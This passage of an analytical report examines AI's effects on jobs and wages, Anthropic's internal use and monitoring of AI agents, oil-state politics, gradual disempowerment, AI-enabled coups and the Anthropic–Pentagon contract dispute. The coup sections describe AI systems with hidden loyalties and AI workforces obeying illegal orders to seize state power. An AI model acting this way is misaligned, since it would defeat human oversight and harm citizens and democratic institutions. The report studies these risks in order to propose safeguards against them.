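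The size of the shortfall depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued. The actual fall is smaller, about 700,000 jobs since April 2023, or roughly 2%, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million. April 2023 was only five months after ChatGPT appeared, too early for many employers to have reorganised around it, so something else probably started the decline. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Their figures on job adverts are more direct evidence for a role for AI. In industries that use it widely, the entry-level share of adverts was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed.

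White-collar employment fell in this report, whereas employment in the most exposed occupations grew by 4% in the ADP sample. The two sources cover different job categories and different firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed only firms that stayed in business and with ADP throughout, and such firms tend to grow faster than average. Their finding of no widespread displacement is therefore a little less reassuring than it sounds.

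Slower hiring weakens the bargaining power even of people who keep their jobs. An employee who can easily find another job can refuse a bad offer or threaten to leave. Irwin and Brown quote Gene Sperling, an adviser to three Democratic presidents: "Tighter job markets give workers options." Those options shrink when openings become scarce, even if nobody has been dismissed and the unemployment rate looks normal.

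### Pay and the labour share

A fall in the value of cognitive work should appear most directly in wages, but so far there is little sign of it there. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay, adjusted for inflation, had changed at much the same rate in more and less exposed occupations, at every age. But if a firm stops hiring its lowest-paid beginners, the average pay of its young staff rises even if nobody gets a raise, so the economists also looked separately at people who stayed with one employer and at new hires. Pay for those who stayed grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs. Starting pay for young hires had no clear relation to exposure, while for older hires it rose slightly faster in exposed jobs.

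Base pay excludes bonuses, commissions and shares, which are largest in the well-paid occupations that AI affects most, so it may not show some of the adjustment. Employers also dislike cutting salaries and may find it easier to hire fewer people first. AI may also be taking over the easy parts of some jobs, which tends to raise the pay of the people who remain, and the expert parts of others, which tends to lower it. These two effects may have roughly cancelled out.

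In Restrepo's model, the labour share can fall while pay holds steady, because output grows and owners of capital receive the increase. Payroll records and unemployment surveys do not measure output, so they cannot show this change.

### Inside Anthropic

AI companies are the heaviest users of their own products, and Anthropic has published more figures about this than most. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) cites two from the company's stock-market prospectus. Claude wrote over 90% of the code that Anthropic contributed to its software in September, and each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The prospectus does not define a contribution, as Montoro points out, so outsiders cannot tell whether the count includes code that engineers later rewrote or threw away.

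Because coding is only part of a researcher's job, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked how much total output would rise with a given increase in code. He used an earlier Anthropic figure, an eightfold increase in code by the second quarter of 2026 compared with 2021–2024. He concludes that coding tools had more than doubled what a researcher gets done, if each line is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the condition is hard to meet because people have little reason to keep code short when a tool lets them produce it with little effort.

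A second measure covers research and development as a whole. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of this work AI performs, using a scale from Epoch AI that resembles the one for self-driving cars and runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% and did none fully autonomously.

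*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains where the 26% comes from. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages for July and grouped them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Anthropic was therefore using its own product to judge how much it depends on that product. A scale with discrete levels can also exaggerate the speed of change, because many tasks just below the threshold in February could have crossed it with only a small improvement.

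METR has since studied the question with unusual access to Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain how to put it together. Supporters of a slowdown, and anyone else who needs to know how close automated AI research is, have to rely on figures that Anthropic selected.

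Anthropic's engineers now spend more of their time directing AI and reviewing its work, and less writing code line by line. But people cannot review everything. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Software checks each action before an agent takes it. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and roughly 50 of those reach a human reviewer.

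For these engineers, AI substitutes for writing code and, so far, complements knowing what to build and whether it works. The wider employment record is consistent with this division. Employers have become less willing to pay beginners for work that AI can do, but still pay experienced people about what they paid before. If thinking in general were losing its value, experienced workers in exposed occupations should be losing pay or jobs relative to everyone else, but by June 2026 payroll records showed no clear sign of either. However, a firm that stops hiring junior analysts today will have fewer experienced ones to promote in ten years.

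## Whether people keep political voice when their work is not needed: the comparison with oil states

No country has yet had to govern people whose work nobody needs. The closest comparison is with countries whose governments live on oil, because such a government can pay its soldiers and officials without asking much of its citizens. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, use these countries to predict what AI will do elsewhere. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

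1. Governments and companies look after people for two reasons. People bring in taxes and profits, and they can threaten the powerful by voting or rebelling.
2. Once AI does people's work better and more cheaply, the money comes from AI, so spending on education or salaries earns no return.
3. AI also makes people less of a threat, because a government with automated surveillance, weapons and offices can spot a revolt early and no longer needs the public's cooperation.
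4. Governments and companies follow their incentives in the long run, since rivals overtake those that don't.
5. They therefore stop investing in people, who lose their living standards and, with them, the power to make demands.

The example of schools shows how much the argument depends on its third step. Drago and Laine accept in *The Intelligence Curse* that parents would probably still want human teachers, but they argue that governments would have no incentive to pay for schools if education no longer raised tax revenue. That may be true of a dictatorship. But a government that has to win elections has a reason to fund schools even if they don't raise revenue, so in a democracy the argument works only if votes stop mattering too. Drago and Laine partly concede this, since they think democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse.

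They also propose a warning sign based on government revenue. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average government's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They write that the curse is taking hold when other states' revenue starts to look like that of these oil states. But they also cite Norway as a country that escaped the curse, so such revenue doesn't show that a state has it. Their example of the Democratic Republic of Congo is weaker still. The country has $24 trillion of untapped minerals and terrible poverty, but untapped minerals bring in no revenue, and in the passage they quote, the World Bank blames conflict and political upheaval.

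### How oil money frees a ruler

Political scientists call a country that lives mainly on such income a rentier state. In the usual definition, foreigners pay the money, it goes straight to the government, and only a few people do the work that earns it. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, describes several ways this could keep a ruler in power. Historians have argued that parliaments in England and France grew strong because kings needed taxes, and a ruler with oil income has less need for them. Political Violence at Glance's *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (2018) summarizes this as "no taxation, no representation". The ruler can also use the money to buy support or pay for police. An economy that grows by pumping oil may never go through the social changes that usually come before democracy.

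Like oil, AI needs few workers for the income it earns. But oil income usually goes first to the state, whereas AI income goes first to companies, and a government would have to tax it.

### Does oil weaken democracy?

Ross studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10 for democracy. States that relied more on oil exports had lower scores five years later, after allowing for their earlier score, their income, the Muslim share of their population and whether they were older OECD members. Relying on oil as much as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did lowered a state's score by about 1.5 points. Food and crop exports had no such effect, which fits the theory, because farming employs many people and the money mostly goes to private growers.

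Oil did much more damage in poor countries. In Ross's model, a new oil field producing $10 billion a year lowers the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if income is $800 per person, but by only 0.16 points if income is $8,000. Large discoveries in Norway, Britain and the United States had no visible effect.

Two of Ross's results make it harder to apply the theory to AI. When he added a measure of how much each government relied on ordinary taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by only 17%, so the link between tax and representation explained a small part of it. He also reports in a footnote that oil's effect was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with its own past. Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, and this comparison removes the effect of those that don't change over time.

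The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo addressed that weakness in 2011. Using data from 1800 to 2006, they compared each country with itself at earlier dates and found no sign that oil or minerals held back democracy. Of 53 states that relied on such resources, they judged that 45 had benefited or been unaffected.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Countries produced almost no oil for most of those two centuries. No country produced as much as $100 worth per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. A handful of Western companies kept most of the profit until the 1970s, when governments nationalised their oil industries or forced better contracts on the companies. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries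 without oil did so more than twice as often as those with it, and five times as often when the paper counted only countries producing at least $500 worth per person as oil countries. Andersen and Ross also pointed out that oil's effect cannot be judged from oil states alone, because many of the 53 became more democratic but the rest of the world did so faster.

Nationalisation gave Andersen and Ross a reason, independent of the data, to expect a turning point, and they got the same result wherever they placed it between 1982 and 1990. This makes it less likely that their result comes from choosing a turning point after seeing the data. The political scientist Ranjit Lall reached a similar conclusion after using statistical methods to fill gaps in the data.

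The most persuasive evidence comes from countries where the oil began to run out. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) followed 36 producers whose output fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. After fifteen years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the general trend, and by about 20 points among the larger producers. A culture or religion that stayed the same can't explain why a country became more democratic as its oil output fell.

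Latin America is an exception. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning found that oil-rich countries there have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. He argues that oil money lets a government help the poor without taxing the rich, who then have less to fear from elections. This would not apply to AI if the rich owned it, because taxing the income from AI would mean taxing them.

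Oil income probably helps dictators survive, at least when the government collects it. AI companies that kept most of their income would be more like the Western oil companies before 1970, except that citizens of those oil states still had work that a government could tax. If wages disappeared, a government would have to get its money from the AI companies and keep them happy instead of its voters.

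### Norway and Equatorial Guinea

When Norway found oil in the late 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since 1905. According to the economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, it also had mostly honest officials, working courts and a watchful press. Norway now has one of the highest standards of living in the world and a national fund worth over $300,000 per person.

In Equatorial Guinea, Teodoro Obiang seized power in 1979, when the country was desperately poor. Oil later brought in more than $8,000 per person a year, but a small circle around the president kept the money. Most people remained in deep poverty, and the state hardly existed outside the security services. Obiang was already a dictator before the oil money came, but it helped him stay in power.

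So in both countries, the income mostly preserved the existing kind of government. Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014), in *The Political Resource Curse*, found the same pattern in 166 countries between 1816 and 2006. They estimated the effect of reliance on resources separately for autocracies and democracies. Greater reliance made autocracies less likely to become democratic, an effect that built up over time, but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived.

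This is the best evidence against the intelligence curse in countries that are already democratic, but it rests on few relevant cases. Of the fifteen states most reliant on oil in Ross's list from the 1990s, Venezuela was the only long-established democracy, and it later became an autocracy. Norway is also a less extreme case than it looks, because about 70% of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still do the work on which their economy and public services depend. Its history shows that good institutions can cope with a large windfall, but no oil state shows whether they could cope if the public contributed almost nothing.

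Oman had about as much resource income per person as Equatorial Guinea, and it too had an autocrat in power from the 1970s. But Sultan Qaboos spent heavily on public services, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such spending to rulers' fear of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect anyone in an AI economy, because a ruler can withdraw concessions once the danger passes and AI would make revolts easier to stop. Even with better services, Omanis did not gain the power to replace their ruler, which shows that governments can look after people who have no political voice.

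### When rulers needed workers and soldiers

An older argument holds that political voice depends on being useful, because rulers conceded the vote when they came to need the public. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) draws on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced more responsive government to the state's reliance on its people for work, taxes and military service. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that European elites shared power in the nineteenth century to head off unrest. Industry had made unrest more dangerous, because workers lived close together in cities and a strike could stop a factory. Mass armies had also given weapons to ordinary men, who could refuse to serve.

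Industry also made the rich less afraid of democracy. Voters can divide an estate into small farms that still grow food, but a divided car factory is of little use, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also benefit from public schools, which train their workers.

Automation could reverse each of these changes. Strikes and draft resistance would lose their force, and owners would gain nothing from other people's education. Owners would also have more to fear from elections, because if most people lived on welfare and a few on investments, voters would have an obvious reason to tax the investments heavily.

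The theory is plausible but hard to test, because literacy, industry, mass armies and democratic ideas spread at much the same time. Needing people is not enough to make a ruler listen to them. The Soviet Union relied on enormous numbers of workers and soldiers but never gave them a real choice of government. The effect can also be slow. Kulveit and colleagues say that investment in education helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies, but only after two generations. If so, the effect might also take decades to fade once people's work is no longer needed.

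### Pensioners still vote

Pensioners seem to be a counterexample to the claim that people lose their political voice when their work is not needed. They do little paid work and cannot be drafted, yet no democracy takes away their right to vote when they retire. Trammell and Ho's point about rich countries' transfers to the elderly applies at least as well to political rights.

Rich democracies have also proved hard to overthrow. *Why Democracies Survive*, a Journal of Democracy article covering 1920 to 2019, finds that economic development still sustains competition between parties and that democracies in trouble have recovered more often than they have collapsed. In *Is democracy in danger?*, Treisman (2021) estimates that the risk of breakdown in the United States is far lower than it was in any democracy that has failed.

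However, every country in these records still ran on human work. Pensioners are a minority among people who work and expect to be old themselves. The pensioners' case shows that a person can keep her vote without doing useful work, but not that everyone would keep theirs if nobody's work were needed.

A defeated president could order the army to keep him in office, but soldiers might refuse, officials might ignore him and strikes might close the ports. If AI systems did all that work and obeyed whoever was in charge, he would need far fewer people to agree before he could stay. A small group planning a sudden seizure of power would benefit in the same way. There is some evidence that technology can already weaken protest. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, cites research showing that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that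 the purchases reduced it. That supports part of Drago and Laine's third step in an autocracy, but it is little evidence about whether a democracy would become one.

It also suggests that wages may be the wrong thing to watch. Voters might be in more danger of losing their political voice in a country that automated its police and army while nearly everyone still had a job than in one that kept human soldiers and officials long after most other jobs had gone.

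### Losing influence without anyone taking it

Drago and Laine mostly imagine a powerful few abandoning everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think that even the powerful could gradually lose control, even if nobody plans it and each AI system does what its user asks. People steer society deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also steer it without trying, because economies, governments and cultures need their work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues believe this second kind of influence matters more, and that we overlook it because we have always had it.

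American consumers account for about 70% of their country's spending, so firms make what households want. If wages shrank and nothing replaced them, firms would turn to other customers. In the milder version of the scenario, people grow richer but have less and less say in the economy, as more of it goes into things like computing facilities for AI. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, the same scarce inputs that weaken Restrepo's guarantee about wages.

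Culture has also depended on people, because ideas spread from person to person. A belief that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, chose and passed on much of what people read. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing became training material for later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was slight, but the character spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

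A government that raised its revenue from AI and used AI to keep order would need its citizens less. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted legislation, both citizens and politicians might need AI just to understand the law.

Kulveit and colleagues expect trouble in one part of society to spread, not healthy parts to correct it. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, win looser rules and grow richer. Their precedent is the tobacco industry, which influenced laws and attitudes for decades. That precedent is less gloomy than they suggest, because governments did eventually tax and restrict smoking.

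They are more convincing about remedies that move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, that makes up for lost wages, but people then depend on the state for their living when it no longer depends on them. Similarly, a government strong enough to protect people from manipulative AI content would have great power over what they could read.

*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)*, a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that both assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because mass unemployment would make voters angry while they could still vote, and many firms would suffer if their customers had no money. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that anyone who held back would lose to a competitor. That problem is serious between rival countries but smaller between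 companies in the same country, because a government can make them all follow the same rule.

Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, describes an even darker outcome, in which elites no longer need other people. He presents it as an unlikely extreme, since he argues that elites have always needed others. Even a brutal feudal lord relied on his steward, his blacksmith and the peasants who grew his food. The owner of a car factory today needs workers and customers, and the state taxes what they earn and spend. If he switched the factory to making robots for his own household, and the robots grew his food and cleaned his house, there would be no wages or sales to tax. He might also stop feeling that he belonged to the same society as everyone else. But the robots would still need land and electricity, which a government can tax even if nothing is sold, though it might not dare to.

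### What broad access would repair

People could lose influence even if they kept their jobs. In *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2026) points out that thinking has always been fairly evenly distributed, because everyone has one brain. People sell much of their thinking to employers, and a chief executive may direct a million times as much thinking as any one of them. But they keep some for themselves, and use it to judge politicians, bargain and look after their own interests. If governments and companies could buy vast amounts of machine thinking, the thinking people keep for themselves would give them much less influence.

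Broad access to AI addresses this problem. A tenant with a capable model could have it read her lease, check a minister's figures and draft her objection to a planning decision. She would still have far fewer AI agents than a large firm, and she would need to trust the ones she had. Carvalho warns that people an AI company disliked might struggle to prove that their agents were working badly on purpose. An open-weight model would give her some protection against this.

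Drago and Laine want to go further by protecting the world against AI catastrophes, spreading AI widely and strengthening democratic institutions. Protection comes first partly because fear of catastrophe leads people to call for central control. They would then favour tools that make people more productive and, later, AI that each user controls, so that ordinary people could still earn a living and challenge established elites. Drago has a stake in this because he co-founded Workshop Labs, and he promotes its "privacy-preserving approach" alongside the argument, according to Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025).

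*The Intelligence Curse* supports its plan to give people their own AI with a comparison to ancient weapons. Bronze was scarce, so the small elite who could fight with it ruled. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and power became less concentrated. The comparison is flawed because an iron sword was useless without someone to hold it, so plentiful iron made each extra man more valuable to his ruler. A fully capable AI agent does not need its owner. Giving everyone a copy would not make their own work necessary again, and in Restrepo's model most of the income would still go to whoever owned the computers.

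Carvalho reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He thinks that AGI cheap enough for small organisations to run themselves would greatly reduce the danger from a few dominant companies and let every country have its own systems. But in his account, the rich would still stop depending on everyone else, however competitive the AI industry is.

A government might need its people again if they owned enough of the computers that run AI to be worth taxing. Keeping people in the army, the police and the civil service, even if machines were cheaper, would preserve their ability to refuse orders. Letting everyone use a good model would not guarantee either. The history of oil gives more support to the third part of Drago and Laine's plan, and to starting early, since Norway's parliament, courts and press were already working when the oil money arrived. If people waited until AI paid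 for most of their country's budget, they would be asking for concessions from a government with little reason to make them.

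## Whether a small group could take power with an AI workforce

Unlike the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, a coup requires plotters. They have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse to help.

### Who refused in August 1991

On 18 August 1991, a group of senior Soviet officials cut off their president, Mikhail Gorbachev, at his holiday home in Crimea, and the next morning announced a state of emergency. The group included the vice-president, the prime minister, the ministers of defence and the interior, and the head of the KGB, the security service. They formally commanded every armed force in the country and sent tanks into Moscow, but by 21 August their coup had failed.

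The plotters' plan depended on people far below them. It required someone to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, then the largest Soviet republic, but nobody did. He reached the Russian parliament building, climbed onto a tank and denounced the takeover. The plotters controlled state television, but its evening news showed him on the tank. Some tank crews joined his side, and tens of thousands of people surrounded the building. The plotters wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm it, but the unit's officers refused. The head of the air force opposed the takeover, and the head of the paratroops stalled. After three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles, the defence minister ordered his troops out of the city.

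The coup failed partly because people refused to cooperate and partly because the plotters hesitated and gave vague orders. The refusals of soldiers and officers did far more to stop it than the general strike Yeltsin called for, which few workers joined.

A coup doesn't always need many active supporters. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, cites the 60 soldiers who overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and the ten who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. They succeeded because the rest of the army did not step in. Officers deciding whether to step in try to guess what everyone else will do, so plotters work hard to look as if they have already won.

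### Replacing the people who could refuse

Davidson and colleagues consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could have enough compute for about 10²³ operations a second. Their estimates of the human brain's computation range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion AI workers, day and night. The range is wide because of the same uncertainty about the brain that affects Restrepo's dates.

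The first danger they describe is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one leader. They don't expect this to happen automatically, since the public and the courts would closely watch what a government put into its army. But a head of state usually has lawful command of the armed forces, and can reasonably ask that military machines obey him. The designers would have to decide in advance what a machine should do when its commander gives an order that may be illegal, or when a president and a court disagree about the law. To prevent a coup, the machine would sometimes have to refuse an order that a general insisted was lawful. Few generals would want to buy such a machine, and in a war they might deploy military AI before anyone had solved this problem.

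AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for somebody else.

The third danger is exclusive access to the models that a company keeps for internal use. For now, its staff need those models for their research, but if AI took over the research, the chief executive might be one of very few people still using them. He would then have better advice than anyone trying to stop him from taking power.

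### From a technical lead to control of a state

One of the paper's scenarios begins with an ordinary company that gets ahead of its competitors. Each step needs something further to be true.

| What happens | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The company's AI takes over AI research, and the company pulls far ahead | Progress speeds up sharply, and rivals that automate a few months later cannot catch up |
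| Its AI takes over other work, including physical work, and the company replaces all its staff | Robots become cheap and capable, and no director, employee or investor prevents it |
| The company takes in trillions of dollars and builds factories and robots | Customers and investors keep dealing with it, and it can get enough land, energy and materials |
| The government tries to break it up, too late | Officials act slowly, or the company manages to delay them |
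| The chief executive orders the robots to build weapons and attack the country's leaders | The AI systems obey a plainly illegal order, and nobody stops the preparations |
| He declares himself head of state | The armed forces cannot respond, and the rest of the country does what he says |

Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI research becomes fully automated. A company with a four-month lead might then gain an advantage similar to the gap between GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, and ChatGPT, which came three years later. Experience gives some support to the fourth step, because competition lawsuits often take years and American law permits a monopoly that does not behave anti-competitively.

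The last two steps are harder to believe. A company can train its systems to refuse illegal orders, and most of the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose are meant to make that training hard to undo. As for the final step, the Soviet plotters also had armoured vehicles in the capital, but their coup failed. Frightening a government out of its offices would not by itself make tax collectors, judges, police and provincial governors obey. The chief executive would also need AI to run the state, or enough people willing to work for him.

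If each of the six steps had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the whole sequence would have a 26% chance. At 50% each, it would have less than 2%. These percentages are only illustrations, but small differences in confidence about each step can greatly change the conclusion. The calculation also covers only one route to power, and a president would not need most of its steps.

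### Presidents and company leaders

A head of state already has legal authority, an army and emergency powers, so he needs only AI soldiers and officials that will not refuse his orders, not better AI than everyone else. He might not need violence either. Governments rarely use many of their legal powers because they lack the staff, and cheap AI would let a leader use all of them against his opponents. He could also use AI to replace the people in bodies that are supposed to restrain him, such as an electoral commission.

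To reduce this danger, Davidson and colleagues propose that no one person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officials or require approval from several, and perhaps a judge could block them. The armed forces would buy AI from more than one developer. Government AI systems would follow the law and would not act to benefit the ruling party, and contracts would limit what officials could do with them.

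The leader of an AI company controls how its systems are made, though he has no army and no right to command one. He can also demand unrestricted use of the systems on the grounds that it makes him more productive. The proposed safeguards therefore mostly apply inside the company. Different teams would handle different stages of training, several people would review the code, and security measures would apply to the chief executive too. The company would keep records of how staff used its models, protect whistleblowers and tell outsiders what its unreleased models could do.

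Independent auditors would look for hidden loyalties, and they would need access to more than the finished model. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, teams with access to the training data found an objective that researchers had hidden in a model, while a team that could only question the model did not.

Hadshar notes that closer government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for a company to seize power but might make it easier for officials. That is a good reason to divide the oversight among several bodies, including the legislature and opposition parties, rather than leave it to the president's staff alone. Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose. They hope that some people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, and that safeguards would prevent most such opportunities.

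### Which safeguards call for wider access

"Share AI widely" is too simple a summary of these proposals. Davidson and colleagues would give different people access to different abilities.

| What the AI can do | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| General thinking and political strategy | The public where possible; otherwise employees, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |
| AI research | The company's employees and auditors |
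| Finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems | First the people who protect critical systems, under supervision; others later |
| Weapons research | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |

The first row supports broad access most clearly. If an opposition party, a newspaper and a trade union can all get advice about as good as the president's, he is less likely to outwit them. In the other rows, the aim is to have several holders who can watch each other, and a few dozen carefully chosen organisations might be enough for that.

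Many of the remaining safeguards do not widen access. Audits, records and rules of military command work the same way however many customers a company has. Security measures narrow access, because they are meant to stop people from using a model without its restrictions. Open-weight models prevent any one group from having exclusive access to their capabilities, but anyone who downloads one can retrain it to ignore its rules. They also give little protection against a leader with a much better model that nobody else has seen.

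### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, the American government tested one of these safeguards, the limits on use that a company writes into its contracts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

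The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he found the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might force it to supply Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. Amodei refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company, including business unrelated to defence.

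In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two restrictions. He argued that the law on surveillance was out of date. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be vital, but said that current AI was too unreliable and could not be trusted to use the judgement that professional soldiers show every day. The refusals of August 1991 were examples of such judgement.

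According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a say, and Common Dreams quotes Parnell as refusing to let "ANY company dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. In the institute's view, a supplier that can withhold or alter an important technology is a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

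The point about accountability is strong, because nobody elected Amodei, and another chief executive might set conditions that most Americans would hate. Parnell's assurance is less convincing, because it covers illegal surveillance, while Amodei was worried about surveillance that is still legal. But even if the Pentagon were completely right on this point, that would justify only buying from someone else, not punishing Anthropic's unrelated business.

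Two separate laws allow the government to exclude a supplier in this way, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The government had first argued that Anthropic could secretly interfere with Claude after delivery, but it backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. The court also noted that officials had threatened to treat Claude as essential and kept negotiating for it after calling the company a danger.

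On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government in the other case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a security risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the same two judges stressed at the May hearing how unpredictable such models are. Courts have good reasons to be careful about telling an army at war what to buy. But if unpredictability is enough to justify excluding a company, the government could exclude almost any AI company that annoyed it, given what it had conceded in California.

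The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems for now, including those that contractors run for it, while the California order blocks the wider boycott. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 the court has overturned three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

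Anthropic turned out to be a fairly weak check on the state. It had no technical way to enforce its two restrictions and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it relied on the customer to keep its word. Its refusal did not make either use impossible because, as Hegseth told Amodei, other suppliers had never raised such concerns. The officers of the Alpha unit had more influence because the plotters had no one ready to replace them.

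The dispute also shows a problem with the proposals of Davidson and colleagues. They want armies to buy from several AI developers, which protects a country against any one of them but also lets a government go to a competitor when one refuses. They argue that a government cannot change a contract's terms on its own, but here the government tried to make refusal so expensive that the company would agree to change them. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts.

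Anthropic's refusal still had some effect. It made a private negotiation public, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor. But it was a court that protected Anthropic from the wider boycott. A company that could switch off its models inside the armed forces would be a stronger check, but it would also give the Pentagon a much better reason to call it a risk.

### Would institutions and rivals prevent it?

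Hadshar expects people who have power now to fight hard to keep it. Voters, legislators, journalists and most business leaders would lose power if a small group took over, so they have good reason to resist if they can tell what is happening. A plotter might also hesitate to rely on AI that could turn on him. He would have much the same problem as the leaders of the 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, who gave orders without knowing who would carry them out.

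These defences take time to work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the last century's inventions arriving ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought deciding within 24 hours would have been much riskier. Courts and parliaments might use AI to work faster, but only if they have access to good enough systems. The courts in the Anthropic dispute took about six months to reach their main decisions. That was quick by legal standards but would be far too slow in the scenario where a company gains three years' progress in four months.

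Rivals with comparable AI would help more. They could check each other's systems, warn the public and supply the people trying to stop a coup. Davidson and colleagues accept that a takeover is much more likely if one developer is far ahead. They also report that the number of groups training the most expensive models rose from four between 2000 and 2020 to more than twenty afterwards, but they forecast that rising costs, automated research and government centralisation will reverse this. Competition is much less useful against a head of state, because if an automated army obeys the president, the number of companies selling AI makes little difference.

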